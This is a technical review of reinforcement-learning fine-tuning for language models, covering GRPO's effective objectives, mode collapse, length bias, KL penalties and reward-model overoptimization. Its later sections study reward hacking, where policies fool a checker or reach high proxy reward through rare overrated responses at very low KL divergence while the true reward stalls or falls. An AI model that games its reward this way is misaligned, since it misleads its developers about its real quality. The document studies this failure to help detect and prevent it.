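The random-number runs collapsed more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues report that most of the runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. But the best policy keeps the starting model's odds of producing 1 rather than 2, so the objective explains collapse onto 1 only if those odds were already extreme, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

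It does little to prevent such an outcome, however. For the invented question, a policy that has dropped one of the correct answers scores almost as well as the best policy:

| Policy | $J$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $J$ at $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy (90% A, 10% B) | 0.770 | 0.9977 |
| Always A | 0.759 | 0.9976 |
| Always B | 0.539 | 0.9954 |

When the objective is this flat, the split between A and B depends largely on the path that training takes. To isolate that effect, drop the penalty and treat each answer as a single choice with an adjustable score $z_i$, counting all wrong answers as one choice. The probabilities come from the *softmax* function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and $J=\sum_k p_k r_k$ is now just the expected reward. Gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, or *gradient flow*, changes each score at the rate

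$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\sum_k r_k\,p_k\,(\mathbf 1\{i=k\}-p_i)=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy learns about an answer only when it gives that answer. For two answers with a reward of 1,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{dz_1}{dt}-\frac{dz_2}{dt}=(p_1-p_2)(1-J)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the first answer is more likely and some answers are still wrong. Each sample of A or B has the same advantage, but A comes up nine times as often and so receives more reinforcement. Solving these equations for the invented question gives the following odds:

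| Accuracy | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 25 to 1 |
| 90% | 73 to 1 |
| 99% | 238 to 1 |

### Does expected reward make collapse inevitable?

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general form of this equation, which allows rewards to differ. They conclude that collapse is a structural consequence of maximizing expected reward, regardless of the algorithm, entropy bonus or KL penalty.

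The derivation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Every policy that gives only correct answers has an expected reward of 1, however it divides them between A and B. The drift comes from the factor $p_i$, which depends on how the update moves the scores. A *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores, and this cancels the factor. The log-odds then change at the rate $r_1-r_2$, which is zero for equal rewards, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 throughout training. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes log-odds that change in proportion to the difference in reward, as they do under the natural gradient, while the theorem describes the dynamics that include the factor $p_i$.

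The theorem also implies that the leading answer's odds grow more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues infer, because that answer's advantage, $1-J$, shrinks as accuracy improves. For the invented question, the odds eventually grow only as the square root of training time.

A KL penalty changes the picture as well. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with one, but their proof covers only the unpenalized case. With exact gradients, the penalized flow can come to rest only at $\pi^*$, where the odds are 9 to 1. It starts by moving away from that ratio, because the penalty has no gradient while the policy still equals the reference model. Once nearly all answers are correct, the penalty pulls the log-odds back at a rate of roughly

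$$2\beta\,p_1p_2\log\frac{p_1/p_2}{9}$$

The log-odds initially widen at a rate of 0.072. At odds of 238 to 1, 76% of groups of 64 responses would contain no example of B, and the return rate is about 0.003 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.00003 for $\beta = 0.001$. A real run could easily end long before the odds recovered. This supports Sinha and colleagues' point that a weak penalty may fail to prevent collapse in practice, although the reason is slow recovery and not the objective.

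One of their experiments shows the same gap between the best policy and the trained one. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to outcome A and seven led to outcome B, with equal rewards. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both outcomes early, but almost all of its samples ended at A. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the best policy would take all 42 equally often and reach B one time in six.

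Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If nine of 16 responses give A and one gives B, all with a raw reward of 1, each A gets a scaled reward of about 1.8 and the single B gets 16. In theory, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward. The method therefore changes the objective as well as correcting the path of optimization, because an answer with half the reward of another keeps half its probability instead of disappearing.

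They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The figures give the share of all valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but FlowRL's result doesn't fit the theory well. Its objective already favours variety, because it matches a distribution over rewards instead of maximizing their average, yet FlowRL did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks. Changing the objective is evidently not enough. Sampling details also mattered a great deal. Across 15 combinations of group size and limits on the scaling, the result for causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table contains the best one.

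The drug-discovery comparison is harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues used the same two tasks and baseline algorithm as GX-Chen and colleagues. On the harder task, their baseline found an average of one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline found 100 in about 1,400. The set-ups must differ in some important way, so part of the reported improvement may reflect a weak baseline.

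### Raters who prefer the familiar

Narrowing can also enter through the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. A reward model trained on such comparisons will learn the preference too. *Verbalized Sampling* represents it as

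$$\tilde r(y)=r^*(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and the reference model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^*(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent is 2, and the odds in the invented question rise from 9:1 to 81:1. The best policy is then narrower than the reference model, even between equally good answers.

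To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more typical one more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These values cannot be used directly as the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. The test also may not isolate a bias, since a more typical response can also be clearer than an equally correct alternative.

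More data of the same kind would not remove the preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. It also cautions against assuming that fine-tuning always reduces variety. In its experiments with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses rather than rewards, some models were more varied than their target, and training could raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to the target.

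### One measurement, several causes

Neither "optimizer pathology" nor "proxy exploitation" describes these results well. A policy that reaches $\pi^*$ has optimized its objective perfectly, and if A and B are both correct, it has not exploited the proxy. Even a policy that always gives A has raised the penalized objective from 0.10 to 0.759, so it does not meet the definition of an optimizer pathology. Designers who wanted both answers would still be disappointed, but the true reward, as defined so far, cannot measure the missing variety because it scores one response at a time and variety is a property of many responses together.

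The derivations trace each kind of narrowing to a source. The objective accounts for the odds between answers inherited from the reference model and for the effect of reward differences on those odds. The path training takes accounts for any further drift between equally rewarded answers. Typicality bias acts through the objective but originates in the reward.

Measuring diversity is not enough to distinguish these causes. Suppose a trained policy gives A 99 times as often as B. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would have these odds if the reward model scored A 0.24 higher, or if the two were equally good and the typicality weight were 0.11. With equal rewards and no penalty, gradient flow would pass through the same odds at an accuracy of about 94%. Measured diversity also depends on the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking models for several responses with their probabilities,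 instead of one response at a time, increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 without retraining.

The owners of a run can use the rewards and the reference model's probabilities to check whether the objective explains the narrowing. For any two responses, they can compute how far the log-odds have moved from the reference model's and subtract the difference in proxy reward divided by $\beta$. The remainder is zero at the best policy, so a large remainder means that the training path has contributed. If the remainder is small, the objective explains the narrowing, but the owners still do not know whether the higher-scoring response was better or merely more familiar. To find out, they need a judgement of quality that does not share the raters' preference for familiar responses.

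## Derivations: when a change of algorithm is a change of objective

The definition of an optimizer pathology assumes that the designers set up training to increase one particular quantity. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) points out that the value of GRPO's surrogate loss cannot be that quantity. When an update begins, every probability ratio equals 1, so the surrogate equals the average advantage in the group. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the surrogate is zero however good the policy is. Its gradient still changes the policy, and to judge whether training has worked, one needs to know which function the gradient steps increase.

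### From advantages to objectives

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, answer this for rewards of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong). Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. The algorithm samples $M$ responses and multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by an advantage $Z$. Suppose that $s$ of the other $M-1$ responses are correct, and that the algorithm then gives a correct response the advantage $b_s$ and a wrong one $a_s$. On average, the response contributes

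$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y Z(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=b_s\nabla p+a_s\nabla(1-p)=(b_s-a_s)\,\nabla p$$

Averaging over $s$ leaves a weight $w(p)$ times $\nabla p$. This is the gradient of $h(p)$, where $h$ is a function whose derivative is $w$. Over a set of questions, training therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(p)$, and the choice of advantage determines $h$.

REINFORCE (1992) gives each correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one 0. Its weight is 1, so it maximizes $p$ itself. Rejection sampling averages the gradients of only the correct responses. It divides by their number, about $pM$, where REINFORCE divides by $M$, so its weight is about $1/p$ and it maximizes roughly $\log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group.

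| Method | Function climbed | Weight at $p=0.05$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

Under REINFORCE, an extra percentage point of success is worth the same on every question. Under GRPO, a point on the hard question is worth 2.3 times as much as a point on the medium one, and under rejection sampling it is worth ten times as much. Designers usually justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce noise, as Davis and Recht note, but the choice also changes how much weight each question gets.

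Verma describes GRPO's division as a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts, at the expense of the 50/50 prompts "where the real information is". That is right relative to REINFORCE, but the medium question still gets a larger gradient than the hard one. $\nabla p$ contains a factor of $p(1-p)$, so it is small when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. With that factor included, GRPO's gradient on a question is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.22 for the hard question and 0.50 for the medium one.

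The weights for rejection sampling and GRPO also assume unlimited samples. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives GRPO weights of 4.3 on the hard question and 2.0 on the medium one with 64 samples, but 2.5 and 1.9 with eight. An engineer who cuts the group size from 64 to eight to save memory therefore moves the objective most of the way towards plain average success.

### Does the choice matter in the end?

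Davis and Recht give a good reason not to overstate the importance of this. All these functions increase with $p$, so if the model is expressive enough and training runs to the end, they share the same best solution, which is to answer every question correctly every time. Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, which lead to the same result on cleanly separable data.

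Their argument preserves much of the distinction. By every method's standard, the same changes count as improvements on a particular question. Training has therefore worked by all of these standards if success has risen on every question, and failed if it has fallen on every question. The verdict depends on $h$ only when success has risen on some questions and fallen on others, or when we want to know how much each question has gained.

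Real runs do stop early, though. In a constructed case, the hard and the medium question share no parameters, and each has one adjustable score, the log-odds of a correct answer. With exact gradients, each score rises at the rate $w(p)\,p(1-p)$. By the time the medium question has gone from 50% to 90%, the hard one has gone from 5% to 12% under REINFORCE, 20% under GRPO and 85% under rejection sampling. All three methods would eventually reach 100% on both questions, but a team that stopped at this point would get three different policies from the same reward. With real samples, rejection sampling would have less of an advantage, because at the start two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer to the hard question.

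Limited capacity can make the difference permanent. Suppose that a small model can do well on one question only at the expense of the other, and that it must settle on one of two policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard question | 5% | 25% |
| Success on the medium question | 90% | 68% |
| Average of $p$ (REINFORCE) | 0.475 | 0.465 |
| Average of $\log p$ (rejection sampling) | −1.55 | −0.89 |
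| Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 1.47 | 1.49 |

REINFORCE favours X, and the other two methods favour Y. If GRPO moves the model from X to Y, average reward falls by a point, and an engineer who tracks it may suspect the optimizer. But the same move increases GRPO's effective objective, the function it climbs. This resembles proxy exploitation, because the effective objective rises while the average reward it stands for falls, though here average reward is itself a proxy for the intended goal.

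### Step size or objective?

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the same division as an adaptive step size, which is a legitimate part of an optimizer. The curvature of $p$, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move, is at most proportional to the variance $p(1-p)$. When the policy nearly always fails a question, the curvature is therefore small and a larger step is safe.

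They prove that GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than REINFORCE if the gradients of different questions do not interfere and the average standard deviation of the rewards stays below 0.4. A question's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 when the policy answers it correctly 20% or 80% of the time, so GRPO has the better guarantee when the policy answers most questions correctly less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. In their experiments on mathematics, dividing by each question's standard deviation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training. With 7 billion parameters, the different kinds of normalization gave statistically indistinguishable results.

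The two readings agree as long as questions do not compete. Each question then reaches the same optimum with or without the division, which affects only the speed. When improvement on one question worsens performance on another, the division also affects where training ends. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different questions were nearly independent early in training and more entangled late in training, so the step-size reading fits the start of a run better than the end.

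A proposed variant, IS-GRPO, picks questions with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards. This offsets GRPO's division by the same quantity, so the expected update stays aligned with the gradient of average success. IS-GRPO kept a small lead at 7 billion parameters, which suggests that an optimizer can take larger steps where the objective is flat without changing how much each question counts.

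### Shaping advantages, choosing rewards

Thrampoulidis and colleagues reach the same result as Davis and Recht independently and extend it to a wider class of algorithms. Many updates have the form of an average gradient over correct responses with weight $\omega_+(p)$, minus an average gradient over wrong responses with weight $\omega_-(p)$. Such an update climbs a function $F$ with slope

$$F'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

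For GRPO, both weights are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ again. A designer can also use the formula in reverse, picking any smooth function of $p$ and deriving the advantages that perform gradient ascent on it, so adjusting advantages is equivalent to choosing a *surrogate reward*. The equivalence holds for large groups, with one update per batch and no clipping, KL penalty or division by response length. Clipping adds its own bias, which can matter even when the rewards are random.

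One of the paper's examples bears on whether optimizer pathologies and proxy exploitation can be separated by definition. Some practitioners multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers in the group, to concentrate on hard questions. The modified update performs gradient ascent on $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the designers care about $p$, the chance of success in a single attempt, the second term looks like a regularizer, because on its own it is largest at $p=0.5$. But the whole expression also increases steadily with the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. If the designers care about that chance instead, the whole expression is the objective and contains no regularizer, even though the update is the same. Similarly, the developers of the language model Kimi 1.5 sampled questions in proportion to the model's failure rate on them, which on this analysis changes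 the objective through the choice of data.

Davis and Recht's reply does not cover every surrogate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also consider $2\arcsin\sqrt p+\lambda H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. They intend the extra term to discourage overfitting to the training questions. At $\lambda=2$, the function peaks at a success rate of about 76%, and above that rate the advantages change sign. Accuracy would level off there even with a perfect optimizer and a perfect checker.

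### With a KL penalty

A KL penalty also changes the end point, even with an ordinary surrogate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) rewrites GRPO's loss as a contrast between correct and wrong samples from the previous policy, weighted by their advantages.

He then assumes that each round of training finds the best policy under the penalty, with the weights fixed by the round before. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate follows

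$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. This is the last section's formula for the best policy, with $\beta$ multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing the reward by a number below 1 weakens the penalty by the same factor.

For a question with $p_{\text{ref}}=0.05$ and a deliberately strong penalty of $\beta=2$, the unnormalized reward leads to a success rate of 8%. GRPO's recursion goes from 5% to 34%, then 13%, 19% and 16%, and settles at about 17%. Every round in this calculation solves its problem exactly, but an engineer who saw success drop from 34% to 13% would probably suspect instability. The drop occurs because the standard deviation is higher at 34% than at 5%, which strengthens the effective penalty. Real runs take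 many small steps and would approach 17% more smoothly. With a weak penalty such as DeepSeekMath's 0.04, both versions end close to 100%.

The same mechanism can help an exploit get started. If the policy earns reward on a question only 1% of the time, and does so by fooling the checker, GRPO's KL penalty on that question starts out effectively ten times weaker. Mroueh cites earlier work in which policies exploited even simple rule-based constraints when the KL penalty was low.

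### Length that nobody rewarded

GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length in tokens before averaging over responses. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 is therefore penalized by 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages the long one a tenth as strongly. Among correct responses, short ones get the larger boost. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and suspected that it partly explained why reasoning models' answers grew longer during training. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign of deeper thought.

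A constructed example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time. Its correct answers always take 1,000 tokens, and its wrong answers are equally likely to take 100 or 1,000. Under the softmax gradient flow used earlier, both kinds of wrong answer initially become rarer without division by length. With division, only the short wrong answers do, and 82% of the probability they lose goes to long wrong answers and 18% to correct ones. Accuracy and length rise together, which looks like exploitation of a checker that favors long answers, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

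Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a remedy by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both divisions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both algorithms while the reward was rising, so some of the growth was not due to the bias. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening after the rise in reward had slowed. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it does not show how much of the change came from the length term alone.

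Other evidence supports the mechanism but leaves its size uncertain. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct answers only, which is consistent with weakly penalized wrong answers driving the growth. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers averaged 281 tokens for the base model and 295 under GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias as minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect samples roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies clipping to whole responses. Question difficulty probably matters too. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions, which produce many wrong answers,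 push length up until the model can solve most of them.

The published objective of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, does not divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. They suggest that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Anyone who judged those runs by the published objective would have been using a function that the code did not optimize.

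If the designers wanted concise answers, such a run can meet the definition of proxy exploitation, but repairing the reward model would not help, because nothing is wrong with it.

Sometimes a reward does include length, and normalization magnifies its effect. Suppose a scorer adds 0.01 for responses under 500 tokens, and all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, four of them short. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.005, so GRPO gives the short wrong answers an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, the same as correct and wrong answers would get in a group that was half right. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.005 and −0.005, so the preference for short answers comes from the reward, but the algorithm makes it 200 times stronger. *EFRame* (2025) warns that side rewards dominate in this way whenever a group is all right or all wrong, and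 that this leads to reward hacking.

### Updates that climb no function

The right objective has been hard to find in the cases so far, but some updates have no corresponding objective. In tasks with several rewarded steps, designers often discount a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by multiplying it by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The exact gradient of the discounted total contains this factor in two places, and most programs leave out the outer one. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the outer factor, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

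Their counterexample has two choices. With probability $p_1$ the policy continues to the second choice, and there with probability $p_2$ it earns a reward of 1. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the log-odds of these choices, the usual update is

$$F_1=\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\qquad F_2=p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of a single function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. The first is $\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$ and the second is the same expression without $\gamma$. They differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient.

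That alone need not do harm, since an update can raise an objective without being its gradient. But it does in a second example, where a single parameter controls the policy at every step and $\gamma$ is 0. Always taking the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always taking the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. The first action is better for both the initial reward and the total, but the update adds up the immediate effects at the first two steps, where the −2 outweighs the 1. Even with exact expected updates, the policy approaches always taking the second action, which is the worst outcome with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks allow similar examples with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or higher.

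This last case is an optimizer pathology on either reading of the goal. In less extreme cases, the diagnosis depends on which reading one chooses. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the same update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total. A run that lowers the discounted total while raising the undiscounted one fails by the objective that many papers state in their background sections, but succeeds by the one that most designers have in mind.

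Standard GRPO gives one undiscounted reward to a whole response, so these counterexamples do not apply to it. But its division by length causes the same problem. Let $R$ be the reward and $L$ the length of a response. Leaving aside the standard deviation and a constant factor, the expected update is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{L}\right]-\mathbb{E}[R]\;\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]$$

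The first term is a gradient, but the second generally is not, because its multiplier, the success rate, changes as the policy changes. If one parameter affects only accuracy and another only length, the test that Nota and Thomas use fails here too. Each step climbs the average of $(R-m)/L$ with $m$ fixed at the current success rate, so the function being climbed changes slightly from one step to the next. No single function describes the whole run, so asking whether the optimizer raised its objective from start to finish requires an objective from outside.

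Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. If it makes one update per batch, its expected update is proportional to the gradient of average success. The stated objective is then the same function that training optimizes, so "failing to raise the objective" has only one meaning.

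## Experiments with a known true reward: exploitation that shows up as KL divergence

A training run can correctly optimize its written objective and still make the model worse, because that objective contains a proxy reward. Experimenters measure how much worse the model gets with a gold reward, a trusted stand-in for the true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. As in Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-n test, a trusted gold model ranks pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model trains on the rankings. The paper's gold model had 6 billion parameters and produced 100,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized the policy against the proxy alone, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its responses with both models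 at every stage.

The design cannot capture every error because the gold model is itself a stand-in for human intentions. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to correlate with one another, so results from this synthetic setting might not transfer to human judgements.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. Two simple curves fitted their results:

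$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient), and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

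Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward fell more slowly. With a larger policy, however, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as with a smaller one.

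Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

Gao and colleagues also found that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the policy's gold reward at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which stopping the run early could also achieve. It did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold widened. Lambert, in his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, writes instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their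 finding may depend heavily on training settings, so it should not be treated as a general law.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall has appeared in different set-ups. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one reward model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting the objective for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

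Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

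where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further divergence cannot raise the bound. If $p$ is 0.01, this happens at a divergence of 2.6 with 600 comparisons and 8.7 with 300,000. A KL reading of 5 would therefore be too high in one project and modest in another, even if both used the same optimizer.

Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters tested how the highest gold reward depends on the amount of data, $M$. It grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The results confirm that poor proxies support less optimization. They don't show what happens when updates are noisy, because the optimization consisted of best-of-n and reweighting a fixed pool of samples.

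### How an exploit can come to look like instability

Suppose the reference model produces a particular worthless response once in a million attempts, and the proxy scores it 1,000 points too high. The illustrative table shows what happens as the policy produces this response more often but otherwise stays the same.

| Share of responses | Added to the mean proxy reward | KL divergence | Groups of 64 that contain it |
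|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 0.006% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 1.06 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 6.2 | almost all |
| 99% | 990 | 13.6 | almost all |

The policy first has to sample the response, or a similar one that the proxy also overrates. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the later decline in gold reward to text unlike the reward model's training data. A reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

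When the response appears in a group of 64, GRPO weights it like the only success in the group, because its score is so extreme that the differences among the other 63 become negligible. The update makes the exploit more probable, so later groups contain it more often, and its probability can multiply within a few updates. As the ratios between new and old token probabilities grow, clipping affects more of the update and KL divergence rises.

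The updates also become erratic. When the exploit makes up 1% of responses, about half of the groups push hard towards it, while the other half reflect ordinary differences in quality. Once it makes up 99%, about half of the groups contain nothing else and produce no reward signal. An engineer would see a surge in KL divergence, many clipped tokens, unsteady updates and possibly a higher gradient norm, and might reasonably suspect the learning rate.

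Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, provide evidence for part of this sequence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO and a small proxy reward model, and used a stronger, separately trained reward model as the gold reward. To make extreme scores more influential, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With an ordinary KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally continued to increase. They explain that a few extreme scores can dominate the gradient estimate and cause abrupt, localized changes in the policy.

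This transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher, so best-of-n would pick the same responses before and after it. Reinforcement learning behaves differently because it averages rewards and scales its updates by them. The collapse therefore came from how the training used the scores as well as from which responses the proxy preferred, which makes it hard to attribute the failure to the reward or the optimizer alone.

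The final step, from unsteady updates to broken text, is less well supported. It is plausible because the policy uses the same parameters for all responses, so large updates towards one response can damage the rest. But a reward model may also overrate broken text, in which case the policy would learn to produce it even if the updates were stable.

### Exploitation at almost no divergence

In the second row of the table, the exploit has already added 10 points to the mean proxy reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. Most teams would not notice a divergence this small. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, the KL penalty is about 0.003.

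Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if rewards under the reference model are *heavy-tailed*, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Those rewards are all larger than $t$, so together they contribute at least $c$ to the mean. If $\bar F(t)$ was their original probability, the KL divergence is at most about

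$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression goes to zero as the threshold rises. The following calculation sets c to 10 and compares a heavy tail with a light, exponential one.

| Threshold $t$ | New share above $t$ | KL, heavy tail ($\bar F=t^{-3}$) | KL, light tail ($\bar F=e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
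| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Each of these policies gains at least 10 points of mean reward. With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme exploits require less KL divergence, which is not the case with the light tail. If the high scores come from errors in the proxy, the true reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before in nearly all of its responses.

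The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily find them. In the constructed example, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective would give the overrated response almost every time, at a KL divergence of about 13.8. Training would pass through low divergence before reaching that policy. A hard cap on divergence, by contrast, directly favours policies that obtain extreme rewards on rare occasions.

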